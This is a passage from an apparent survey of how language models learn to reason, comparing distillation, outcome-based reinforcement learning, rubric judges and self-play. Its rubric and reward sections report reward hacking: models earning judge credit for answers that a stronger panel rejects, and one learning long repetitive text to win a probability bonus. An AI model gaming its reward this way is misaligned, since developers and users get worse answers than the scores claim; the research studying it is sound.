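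Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy rises and then falls as traces get longer, and that the best length is longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models. The most capable teacher model is not always the best one to copy. Li and colleagues found that training on traces that move steadily towards an answer can work better than training on traces that branch in many directions.

### Where the reasoning in the traces came from

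The view that reasoning comes from outcome training can still account for these results. R1 and QwQ-32B, two of LIMO's three teachers, learned to reason partly through outcome training, so the traces their students imitate are partly a product of rewards. On this view, distillation shows that reasoning is easy to copy once a model has it, but not how the first model got it.

The scores fit this reply, since none of these students overtook its main teacher on AIME 2024. R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 72.6% for its best student, and Gemini scored 60.0%, compared with 56.7% for s1. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Copying also left some room for improvement through outcome training, which Chen, Min and colleagues used to raise the AIME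 2024 score of DeepSeek's smallest distilled model to 39.3%, from the 28.9% DeepSeek had reported.

The reply would be weaker if outcome training worked only on models already trained on machine-written traces. R1's base model had been trained on many of these, so DeepSeek also applied outcome training to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, before the first widely known reasoning model. After about 10,000 steps, it solved 22.3% of AIME 2024 and 18.1% of AIME 2025. The ordinary fine-tuned version solved 7.9% and 4.6%. So outcome training can produce a considerable gain without a reasoning model to copy, though a much smaller one than distillation.

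If human-written traces taught reasoning just as well, however, outcome training would be convenient but not necessary. The evidence favours machine-written traces but does not settle the question. *DeepSeek-R1* states that models distilled from a strong teacher consistently outperform those trained directly on human-generated data, but its distillation tables include no model trained on human data. In the LIMO experiment, training on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath made the starting model worse. But worked solutions usually leave out false starts, so they differ from machine-written traces both in source and in how much of the search they record.

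People rarely write down everything they try. The distilled model of Hu, Lu and colleagues wrote about 14,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2024, and few mathematicians have ever recorded an hour's work in such detail. Human text may therefore be poor training data for reasoning because it is incomplete, even if the thinking behind it was excellent.

Human traces may also work poorly for training because their style differs from the student's. Yu and colleagues report a finding by Chandra and colleagues that a model can learn better from traces paraphrased by a language model, even with errors in them, than from manually written ones. They suggest that similarity to the student's style may matter more than correctness. If the paraphrases change only the wording and keep the human reasoning, then models can learn well from human reasoning. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would record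 people's full thinking on hundreds of hard problems, rewrite it in the student's style, and compare it with R1's traces on the same problems.

### Memorising and generalising

A student that copies traces might also learn only the tasks in them. Chu, Zhai, Levine and colleagues tested this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) by comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on outcomes. They used GeneralPoints, a card game in which the model must combine the values of four cards to reach a target number, and V-IRL, in which it must navigate real city streets. Each task had a text-only version and a version with images. After training, they changed the rules, for example by giving the face cards different values, or the appearance of the images.

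Outcome training improved performance under both the original and the changed rules. Fine-tuning helped only with what the model had been trained on, and performance under changed rules declined as fine-tuning continued. Outcome training on the versions with images also made the models better at recognising what the images showed. But Chu and colleagues had to fine-tune the model to stabilise its output format before outcome training could succeed, so the model that generalised had been trained with both methods.

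One likely reason for the difference is that outcome training uses the model's own attempts. The model practises in the situations its own choices lead to, as the learner does in DAgger, and little in the training pushes it to change how it handles anything else. Fine-tuning trains it on text it would seldom have written, which can disturb other abilities. Huan and colleagues found that models lost some general ability after fine-tuning on mathematics.

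Researchers have since disputed how general the contrast is. For models that handle both images and text, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes reinforcement learning's advantage to the data it learns from and proposes filtering the fine-tuning data to narrow the gap. According to Yu and colleagues, fine-tuning generalises better with long traces, good data, strong base models and enough training. With varied prompts, fine-tuning on traces can generalise better than reinforcement learning.

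The length of training also complicates the comparison. Ren and colleagues found that performance on unfamiliar tasks fell at first and then recovered as fine-tuning continued, so stopping early could make a model look as if it had only memorised. Jin and colleagues saw performance rise and then fall, possibly because they used different tasks. The title *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* describes a real risk of imitation, but the later results suggest that the risk depends on what the model imitates and how.

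### How to take a step and when to take it

The survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues also covers studies of what each method changes inside the network. Some examined *attention heads*, the components that let a model draw on earlier parts of the text. Fine-tuning and distillation brought many new heads into use for reasoning, while GRPO activated far fewer and kept adjusting which ones it used. Other studies decomposed the weights into directions of different strength. They found that reinforcement learning mostly rotates the strongest directions, and that these rotations can partly reverse the drop in performance on unfamiliar tasks that fine-tuning causes.

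The changes to the weights can also be small. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) cites work that recovered 73% to 90% of reasoning performance by training only *rank-1 adapters*, which make the simplest kind of change to each weight matrix. This suggests that the model already had much of what it needed to reason. But a small change to the weights can have a large effect on behaviour, so the result does not measure how much the model learned.

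Venhoff and colleagues went further and tried to rebuild the trained model's reasoning from parts of the base model:

1. **Finding the kinds of step.** They recorded the trained model's internal activity while it reasoned, and averaged it over each sentence. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that describes each record using a few recurring patterns, sorted the sentences into between 5 and 15 categories, such as numerical calculation. A language model then named the categories.
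2. **Fitting steering vectors.** They fed the trained model's traces to the base model and found the places where the two models predicted different next tokens. For each category they fitted a *steering vector*, a set of numbers added to the base model's activity partway through the network. They chose the numbers to make the trained model's token more probable at those places.
3. **Deciding when to steer.** The autoencoder also served as a classifier. Applied to the trained model's activity at a given token, it picks out the category of step that the trained model is about to take.
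4. **Running the hybrid.** The base model writes the solution while the trained model follows along. Where they agree on the next token, the hybrid writes it. Where they disagree, the classifier chooses a category, and the matching vector steers the base model.

If the hybrid does as well as the trained model, the base model must already be able to take the steps, and training must mainly have taught it when to take them. The table gives the percentage of the gap between the base and trained models that the hybrid recovered. The last column uses 1,000 MATH problems that appear in neither MATH-500 nor the data for the vectors.

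| Trained model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | 83.0 | 95.3 | 107.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | 71.3 | 82.7 | 88.3 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 87.8 | 49.7 | 49.1 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | 93.6 | 59.8 | 49.2 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | −3.0 | 5.7 | −8.5 |
| R1-Distill 8B | −3.4 | 1.2 | −5.5 |
| R1-Distill 14B | 22.2 | 18.3 | 15.4 |
| R1-Distill 32B | 31.8 | 14.8 | 12.5 |
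| QwQ-32B (fine-tuning, then outcomes) | 29.1 | 14.3 | 16.3 |

The four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which learned from outcomes, average 76%. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distilled models. The four distilled models in the table average about 8.5%, or 11% with QwQ-32B included.

They conclude that outcome training teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while distillation teaches it new steps. This fits the two methods, since outcome training reinforces what the model itself writes and distillation trains it to reproduce what a teacher wrote. In tests of the hybrid on two of the outcome-trained models, choosing the category at random cut the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model.

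The three 32-billion-parameter models give the cleanest comparison because they all started from Qwen2.5-32B and ended with similar scores. Steering the base model with the vectors and classifier from Open-Reasoner-Zero raised its MATH-500 score from about 61% to 82%, while steering with those from either of the other two raised it only to about 66%.

However, the average of 76% overstates the recovery for the larger models. On the two sets of MATH problems, the hybrid recovered only 49% to 60% of the gap for the models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The highest figures come from the smallest model, whose whole gap was less than 10 points. About half of what outcome training added to the larger models on harder problems is therefore still unexplained, and it could include new steps.

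Some of the scores also look odd. Venhoff and colleagues report 95.8% on MATH-500 for Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B with responses limited to 2,048 tokens. Hu, Lu and colleagues measured 90.7% for the same model with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and its responses averaged about 4,200 tokens. The graders may have differed, but the exact percentages deserve some caution.

The low recovery for distilled models is harder to interpret. Venhoff and colleagues accept that it could come from a weakness in how they fitted the vectors rather than from new steps in the distilled models. Distillation changes a model's style a great deal. Hu, Lu and colleagues found that their distilled model often used words such as "wait" and "maybe", which the base model hardly used. Five to fifteen vectors may be too few to reproduce so many changes, whether or not the changes involve new reasoning. The hybrid steered 12% to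 24% of tokens for the distilled models, compared with 5% to 12% for the outcome-trained ones.

This account of distillation is in some tension with the view that a thousand traces only bring out latent ability. The number of traces may explain the difference: a few might mostly elicit steps that a large model already knows, while hundreds of thousands might also teach new ones. The distilled models here had imitated 800,000 samples, and these studies did not apply the method to s1 or LIMO.

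All nine trained models have open weights and at most 32 billion parameters. All the tests are in mathematics, where the kinds of step are fairly easy to identify. It is not known whether the same division would appear in much larger models with longer outcome training, or in work where the useful steps are less familiar.

Even if the division holds, outcome training may still add reasoning. A student may know how to substitute a variable, split a problem into cases and argue by contradiction, yet fail an exam because they can't tell which method a problem needs. Most teachers would say this student still has to learn to reason about the subject.

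The earlier example of a 20-step solution supports the teachers. If training makes a model choose its next step much more reliably, a long solution can go from practically unreachable to common. By the definition used here, that is new reasoning, even though the model has learned no new step. Venhoff and colleagues did not measure success over many attempts, so their experiment does not show how often this happens. But if outcome training teaches a model when to use the steps it knows, that partly supports the third thesis, not only sharpening.

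## How much imitation has to come first

Outcome training on language models almost always starts from a model that has learned to predict human text. The best-known reason to think developers could skip this stage comes from the board game Go. DeepMind first trained its program AlphaGo to predict the moves in recorded human games, then improved it by having it play against itself. In 2016, AlphaGo beat one of the world's strongest players. AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, used no human games and began with random moves. After about three days of playing against itself, it was stronger than the version that won in 2016. AlphaZero then extended the method to chess and shogi.

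Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, said that AlphaZero improved on AlphaGo because it used no human knowledge (*Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Patel). AlphaZero also had a different architecture, as Patel noted, so the comparison doesn't show how much dropping human games helped. In the better-controlled Go experiment by Han and colleagues, self-play alone also won, but a penalty had kept the other networks close to what they had imitated.

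### What Go supplies

Go has several features that most language tasks lack:

- The rules are exact, so a program can work out the consequences of any move cheaply and without error, and can play millions of games.
- A program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength. It wins about half of its games at every stage of training, so the results never become predictable.
- Every game ends with a definite result, and even two players who move at random produce a winner.

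A language model that picks tokens at random, by contrast, would never earn a reward.

AlphaGo Zero also learned from more than the results of its games. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, and its developers trained the network to match the move probabilities this search produced. The network therefore had a target covering up to 362 moves for every position, as well as the result of the game. The search was reliable because the rules of Go are exact. So AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a system can become superhuman without human examples, but weak evidence that a pass or fail at the end of each attempt would be enough.

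Formal mathematics is more like Go than most language tasks are, because a program can check every step of a proof. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) uses it as its main recent example. DeepMind's AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, still started with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated 100 million more, a thousand times as many, by interacting with a proof checker.

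### The dispute over human data

Silver and Sutton argue that a model that imitates people can reproduce many human abilities competently but probably can't exceed them in many important fields. In their view, developers have already used most of the text that could still improve a strong model, or soon will, and a new theorem or technology is by definition missing from existing text. They also worry that a model will inherit the mistakes in the reasoning it imitates. A model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past both views by testing them against the world.

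Silver and Sutton's own history of the field gives imitation an important role, however. Reinforcement learning mastered board games, video games and other simulated tasks, but it did not extend to open-ended problems. Training on human text then produced much more general systems, but they lacked AlphaZero's ability to discover new knowledge. Silver and Sutton want to combine the two, and they expect experience to "dwarf" human data in scale. That expectation concerns proportions, so a system could meet it while still starting from human text. According to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the idea at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence, with reported initial funding of around a billion dollars.

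Sutton went further in the interview, rejecting Patel's suggestion that imitation provides a good *prior*, meaning a starting point from which a model gets some answers right that rewards can then reinforce. He argued that a prior belief has to be about something that can turn out true or false, and that a text predictor has no goal that would make one reply right and another wrong. In his view, an agent needs to predict what will happen, while a text predictor predicts what a person would say.

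Patel objected that a model trained to solve olympiad problems seems to have a goal. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is more like computation or planning, while the behaviour of the physical world has to be learned from its consequences. This narrows the disagreement considerably, because most experiments on outcome training in language models use mathematics or programming, and Sutton's objection to language models is mainly about other domains.

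He also relied on his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that methods built on human knowledge eventually lose to general methods that make better use of growing computing power. He said that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and then switch to scalable methods, but that in practice this has always turned out badly. He speculated that researchers become psychologically attached to the human knowledge.

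In a later reply, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel pointed out that AlphaGo became superhuman even though it had started from human games. He takes AlphaZero's greater strength to show that human data stop helping much at a large enough scale, and he sees no sign that they must do harm. He borrows a comparison of human text to fossil fuels, which are limited in supply but were needed to get from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels. He thinks somebody will probably build a system that learns everything from scratch and beats the best earlier systems. But he denies that such a system has to come first, arguing that nobody could have trained a model to win olympiad gold by rewards alone.

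The two also disagreed about how people learn. Sutton said that infants try things and see what happens, and that copying examples is not a basic learning process in any animal. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so each generation has to imitate the last. Sutton accepted this but called imitation a small addition to trial and error. How much imitation adds depends on the ability. Squirrels get by without copying examples, but most of the reasoning that people want from language models uses mathematics, programming languages and scientific concepts that earlier generations built up.

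The evidence from Go supports Patel on the narrow point, since starting from human games did not keep AlphaGo below human level. Sutton predicts more broadly that a system that did not start by imitating humans would overtake language models, but no one has yet tested this outside games and similar closed problems.

Sutton also thinks an agent should learn from more than reward. His ideal agent uses everything it observes to learn a model of how the world responds to its actions, and reward is only a small, though crucial, part of that information. Current outcome training makes much less use of what happens during an attempt, which is one reason critics consider it inefficient.

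### Information per rollout

Patel describes imitation as reinforcement learning in which each attempt lasts one token and the reward depends on how well the model predicted it. But a learner gets much more information from imitation than from rewards alone. After "The capital of France is", a text predictor sees that the next token is "Paris". A learner that receives only rewards has to guess a token and finds out only whether the guess was right. With 100,000 possible tokens, an untrained learner would need about 100,000 guesses on average to find the right one.

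Information theory measures the difference in *bits*, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. If a model gives the correct answer a probability $p$, seeing that answer provides $-\log_2 p$ bits. Finding out only whether an attempt succeeded provides, on average,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The table compares the two for an answer one token long.

| Chance of success | Bits from seeing the answer | Average bits from pass or fail |
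|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.01 |

A pass-or-fail reward therefore carries at most one bit per rollout, however long the rollout is. When the model almost always fails, another failure provides almost no information. This is another way to describe the problem of groups with no successes. Self-play avoids it by keeping the chance of winning near 0.5, and a curriculum is meant to do something similar for a language model.

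*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, 2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates the size of the gap in practice. A token of text carries at most about 16 bits, enough to pick one token from the whole vocabulary. For most of pretraining it carries about 3 bits, because the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable. As a rough check, Ord assumes that GPT-4 has about $10^{12}$ parameters, which can store some $3\times10^{13}$ bits, and was trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens. That is about 3 bits of storage per token.

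For outcome training, Ord assumes rollouts of more than 10,000 tokens, based on the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, so each token provides less than 0.0001 bits of information. An agent working on a task that takes a person an hour or more might write a million tokens before it receives a reward, which lowers the figure to a millionth of a bit. He concludes that the shift to outcome training reduces the information available per hour of computing by a factor between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

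R1-Zero shows how little information the rewards in reinforcement learning can carry. Its training used about 5.3 million rollouts, so if each accuracy reward was 0 or 1, those rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits. At 3 bits per token, that equals about 1.8 million tokens of text, or roughly fifteen novels. Yet the model's score on AIME 2024 rose about fivefold. Either the bits were unusually useful, or the base model was already close to the trained one, or both.

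Ord cautions that such figures are upper limits on how much a model could learn, not measures of how much it does learn. Developers can raise the limit by giving partial credit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits per attempt that way. Much of the information in text is also of little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

His best guess is that, with so little information to learn from, a model can become very good at the tasks it practises but will improve less at everything else. Pretraining, by contrast, taught models thousands of skills that nobody had planned. He gives the example of DeepMind's Atari programs, where training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. When Patel raised this point, Sutton replied that the developers had never tried to build one agent for all the games. But he added that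 no current method reliably produces good generalisation, in language models or anywhere else. Experiments with language models have still found some transfer between tasks, such as gains in school mathematics after training on generated puzzles.

### Few bits, well aimed

In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), Millidge began by accepting the argument from information but was puzzled that outcome training works so well. He points out that it can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand steps. Strong gains sometimes appear within ten steps, while ten steps of pretraining achieve practically nothing.

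Millidge's explanation is that most of the information in a page of text concerns things like wording, which hardly affect whether a solution is right. For a developer who wants correct solutions, that information is noise, and it can obscure the part of the training signal that matters. A reward for success carries at most one bit, but that bit is about exactly what the developer wants. As Millidge acknowledges, this assumes that the reward measures the right thing.

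In support, he argues that density of information cannot be what matters, because fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts provides a target at every token and still works less well than reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues found the same in their string-function experiments. However, this comparison supports his explanation less than it seems to, because the model wrote those attempts itself, so their tokens contain little that it did not already know. The new information is which attempts succeeded, and reinforcement learning uses both the successes and the failures. His explanation may still be right for human text, where the tokens do contain something new.

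Millidge agrees with Ord that rewards provide very few bits of information. He concludes that outcome training can succeed when the model needs only a small, precise change, but cannot teach anything that requires a great many bits, such as a language. He thinks this also explains why older reinforcement learning was so slow. A program learning an Atari game from nothing had to learn from rewards how to see and act as well as how to play, while a person picks up the same game in minutes because they can already see and act.

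Pretraining also replaces much of the *exploration*, the search for actions worth rewarding, that held back earlier systems. A network that starts at random can get stuck, because poor play produces poor data, which reinforce poor play. A pretrained model starts with a huge range of sensible things to try. When that range does not include what a new task requires, developers usually add mid-training on similar material instead of waiting for the model to discover it. Millidge thinks this is why mid-training has become more important as tasks have become harder. If so, the growth of outcome training has increased the demand for well-chosen imitation, the opposite of what Silver and Sutton would expect from a shift towards experience.

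### Dividing the credit

The strongest claims for imitation go beyond calling it a necessary start and hold that it supplies nearly all of what current models can do. One way to make this precise is to count *bits of selection*, the number of times that training doubles the chance of success. Suppose that a random policy would complete a task with a probability of $10^{-100}$, that text prediction raises this to 0.1%, and that outcome training raises it to 90%. Text prediction has then contributed

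$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-100}} \approx 322$$

bits, and outcome training has contributed $\log_2(0.9/0.001) \approx 10$.

The starting figure is invented, but almost any realistic one gives the same result. Even in the earlier example of a 20-step solution, outcome training adds only about 65 bits by raising the success rate of each step from 10% to 95%. Text prediction still accounts for most of the total, because a random policy would have practically no chance of writing 20 correct steps.

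This count is a poor guide to reasoning because most of the 322 bits go towards producing words and grammatical sentences. A model that had read only novels would gain many of those bits and still be useless at the task. The count confirms that imitation teaches a model far more in total, but not that imitation taught the reasoning. The last 10 bits turn a system that fails 999 times in 1,000 into one that people can rely on.

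Reasoning traces also provide evidence. In ordinary outcome training, the reward depends on the result, not on whether the trace is readable. If this training had transformed the model, we might expect its traces to drift into unreadable text. Current models' traces can be odd, but people can still read most of them, which suggests that patterns learned from human text still determine how the models reason. Silver and Sutton would presumably agree that this is a limit of current methods, since they expect that a system learning from experience could find more efficient ways to think than human language.

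However, a model's reasoning could change more than this argument allows while its traces stay readable. Mathematicians record new ideas in mostly familiar words, so a model could reason in new ways and still write ordinary sentences. A trace can also leave out much of what determines the answer. Many training recipes limit how far the model can move from its starting policy, which would preserve its wording whether or not its choice of steps had changed.

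SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI give the later stages of training more than half of their computing power. That could make sense even if pretraining supplies most of a model's abilities, because companies decide what to fund by what the next dollar buys, and pretraining has steeply diminishing returns. For example, if the reducible part of the loss falls with computing power to the power of −0.05, ten times more computing power removes only about 11% of it. A company may therefore gain more by spending its next dollar on reinforcement learning on outcomes. Copying another model's traces would be cheaper, but a company with the best model has no better one to copy.

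The returns to outcome training may also diminish. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare the gains from more reinforcement learning with the gains from letting the finished model think for longer. He estimates that a company typically needs 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more thinking. Companies could afford early increases of that size because they had started with very little reinforcement learning, but he expects such increases to become impractical soon.

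Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) finds his framing useful but considers the data on how reinforcement learning scales too thin to rely on heavily. In the chess scaling law of Shen and colleagues, models with more pretraining also gained more from each increase in outcome training. Where this holds, each stage makes the other more valuable, so no single percentage can divide the credit between them.

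### Starting the rewards earlier

A more direct way to find out how much imitation a model needs is to begin outcome training before pretraining is finished. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* did this with copies of a 1-billion-parameter model saved at different points in pretraining, and tested them on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. After pretraining on only 4 billion tokens, outcome training raised the model's single-attempt success rate from about 2% to about 18%. At many points, applying reinforcement learning directly did as well as the usual sequence of fine-tuning on demonstrations and then reinforcement learning. It also worked better than fine-tuning when correct demonstrations were scarce.

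A starting success rate of 2% is low but sufficient. If the rate were the same for every problem, a group of 16 rollouts would contain at least one success about 28% of the time. But for some copies saved between 4 and 10 billion tokens, training succeeded or failed depending on the *random seed*, the number that determines the random choices in a run.

Some of the gain may also come from learning the test format. The untrained copies could not reliably follow instructions, so the researchers put eight worked examples in their prompts. The trained models got no examples, but they had been rewarded for using the right format. The scores also come from single attempts, so the gain may be sharpening, in which training makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce.

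Four billion tokens is little by the standards of current models, but a person reading for an hour a day would need more than 500 years to finish it. The content of the text probably matters as much as its length, as the experiments of Zhang, Neubig and Yue with rare kinds of story suggest. The minimum amount of imitation therefore depends on the task, because a model needs enough relevant text to succeed at that task occasionally.

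All of these experiments still involve some imitation. R1-Zero, the usual example of reasoning learned without demonstrations, began with a fully pretrained model whose training data included many reasoning traces. Millidge thinks rewards alone could not teach a model language, and the tiny odds of earning a reward by guessing at random support his view. Even the system that Han and colleagues have proposed but not built, which would learn to reason in synthetic games, would become part of a language model trained on text.

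## Goals that have no answer key

The experiments so far mostly rewarded answers that a program could check, so they provide little evidence for the fourth thesis, that outcome training would also supply reasoning for open-ended objectives. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that open-ended writing, such as advice, explanations and fiction, accounts for 56% of what people ask language models to do.

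GRPO reinforces the rollouts that score better, so it needs a score for each rollout but not an answer key. The hard part is finding a score that rises only when the answer gets better. Developers have taken scores from written rubrics, judges that compare answers, the probability of a reference answer, the results of games, and the final state of a long task.

### Rubrics scored by a model

A *rubric* is a checklist of what a good answer should contain or avoid, with a weight for each item. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a separate rubric for each question, usually with a reference answer to work from. A second model, the *judge*, then reads the question, the trained model's answer and the rubric. If $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it does not, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion, the reward is

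$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

An exact check is the special case with a single criterion, which is that the answer matches the known one.

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severely acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a total of 780 units but recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria (using the right formula and recommending about 150 units), three important ones, one optional one and one *pitfall*, which is a mistake to avoid. In training, each criterion of these four kinds had a weight of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively, so the seven criteria total 5.3. An answer that recommended 600 units, four times the reference dose, but met every other criterion would still get a high reward of 4.3/5.3, or about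 0.81.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria supplied by doctors, and tested it on 1,000 others. In the version that worked best, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10, so nobody had to choose weights for the individual criteria.

| Training method | HealthBench score (%) |
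|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's mark, without a rubric | 23.9 |
| Judge's mark, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubrics by a model that saw no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubrics by people | 34.8 |
| Rubrics by a model that saw a reference answer | 35.9 |

Rubric training beat imitation of expert answers by about 15 points on HealthBench, as the fourth thesis would predict. However, HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so it favours a model trained to satisfy them. GPT-4o-mini gave the rewards during training and also graded the finished models in the main results, so some of the gain may come from learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. Rubric training also helped on GPQA, which is multiple-choice, though it improved on training without rubrics by at most 7% in relative terms.

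Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined how much of such a gain is real. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, then had a panel of three stronger models regrade its answers against the same rubrics. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rewards kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria (those for which the model had gained credit since the previous check) that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger training judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

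Both judges wrongly gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, implied a point without stating it, or addressed the right topic but missed the specific claim.

A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer, because the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare a model's answers from before and after it was trained with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it had the medical rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

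The rubrics' content probably explains this. About 90% of their weight went to including something, and less than 9% to being correct or leaving something out. It is easy to list the facts a good answer should mention, but much harder to list every way an answer could mislead. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfall criteria made no difference to the HealthBench score, and suggest that model-written pitfalls may be too vague to catch real mistakes. The panel also consists of language models, which may share some of the training judge's weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once in each setting.

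### Judges that compare answers

Choosing the better of two stories is often easier than scoring either one out of ten. In pairwise comparison, a judge receives a prompt and two answers, and the reward depends on which answer it chooses. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes such comparisons as generally more stable than separate scores.

Some recipes compare each answer with a good text the model didn't write. *Writing-RL* (2025) does this for long pieces, and shows the judge the model's text second because that position is a disadvantage. Its judge reached an agreement of 0.75 with human judges. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instructs a similar judge not to favour an answer for its position or length. If a judge stays biased despite such instructions, training will teach the model to exploit the bias.

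Motwani and colleagues compared the model's own rollouts with each other and rewarded each one by the share of the others in its group that it beat. A group of 8 rollouts has 28 pairs to judge on each criterion, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size. The judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, so the method needs no stronger teacher, but the model must be better at recognising good stories than at writing them. To test this, they had the model write several stories and pick the best one. GPT-5.2 picked that story over an unselected one more than half the time. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one.

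They also changed the goal during training. When they trained on a single criterion, such as the coherence of the plot, the model kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of its stories peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. So they started with one criterion and added another every 100 steps, giving the newest criterion half the weight.

After this training, three professional annotators preferred the 4-billion-parameter model's stories to those of its starting version 70.5% of the time. In a separate test judged by GPT-5.2, the trained model beat the starting model 73.9% of the time. A model trained on marks from a fixed rubric won 57.5% of the time, and one trained on comparisons of answers using a fixed rubric won 69.6%. Comparing answers therefore produced most of the improvement in fiction. On HealthBench, adding the criteria gradually mattered more. Motwani and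 colleagues attribute the difference to the criteria, since a judge can check whether an answer lists every side effect more reliably than whether a story has a clear plot.

The human ratings make this one of the better results for the fourth thesis, because they show that the model did more than learn its judge's preferences. But a judge that only compares stories has to pick a winner even when both are bad. When Claude 4.5 Opus judged the stories, the trained model won 59.2% of comparisons, yet its average rubric score fell slightly, from 40.8 to 40.0. The experiment also measures the quality of fiction, not reasoning. The gain may be sharpening, since the judge can only choose among stories that the model already writes.

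### The probability of a reference answer

Many questions have a good written answer that a program cannot match word for word, such as an explanation of why a war began. For these, the model first writes a reasoning trace $z$. The training program then puts the reference answer $a^*$ after the trace and calculates how probable the model considers it. In *GeneralThinker* (2026), this part of the reward is

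$$\log \pi(a^* \mid x, z) = \sum_t \log \pi(a^*_t \mid x, z, a^*_{<t}).$$

A trace that leads towards the reference answer makes it more probable and earns a higher reward, without any judge.

The logarithm matters for long answers. Suppose the reference answer has 200 tokens, and the model gives each token a probability of 0.90 after one trace and 0.92 after a better one. The probabilities of the whole answer are about $7 \times 10^{-10}$ and $6 \times 10^{-8}$, both practically zero, while the logarithms are −21.1 and −16.7. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that plain probabilities failed on long answers for this reason, and that log-probabilities worked on both short and long ones. *RLPR* (2025) instead uses the probability of each token, which does not shrink as the answer gets longer.

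This reward is very close to imitation. With an empty trace, the reward is the negative of the next-token loss on the reference answer. In the experiments in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, the traces for long answers stayed very short, and training then largely followed ordinary fine-tuning. The reward also penalises reasoning that leads to a different but equally good answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) reduces this problem by measuring how probable the reference answer becomes after the model's own answer, so an answer with the same meaning in different words can still score well.

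The reference answer has to come from somewhere other than the model's own response. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested a bonus for responses to which the starting model assigned high probability. The model learned to write long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

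### Self-play in games

The result of a game can replace the judge. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a simplified poker. The same model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move. The winner received a reward of 1 and the loser −1. As with AlphaGo Zero, the opponent improved along with the learner. Throughout training, the model won 50% to 53% of its games against a slightly older version of itself.

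The two sides of a game are often unequal, since whoever moves first in tic-tac-toe has an advantage. Liu and colleagues therefore subtract the average result for that game and that side:

$$A = R - b_{\text{game, side}}.$$

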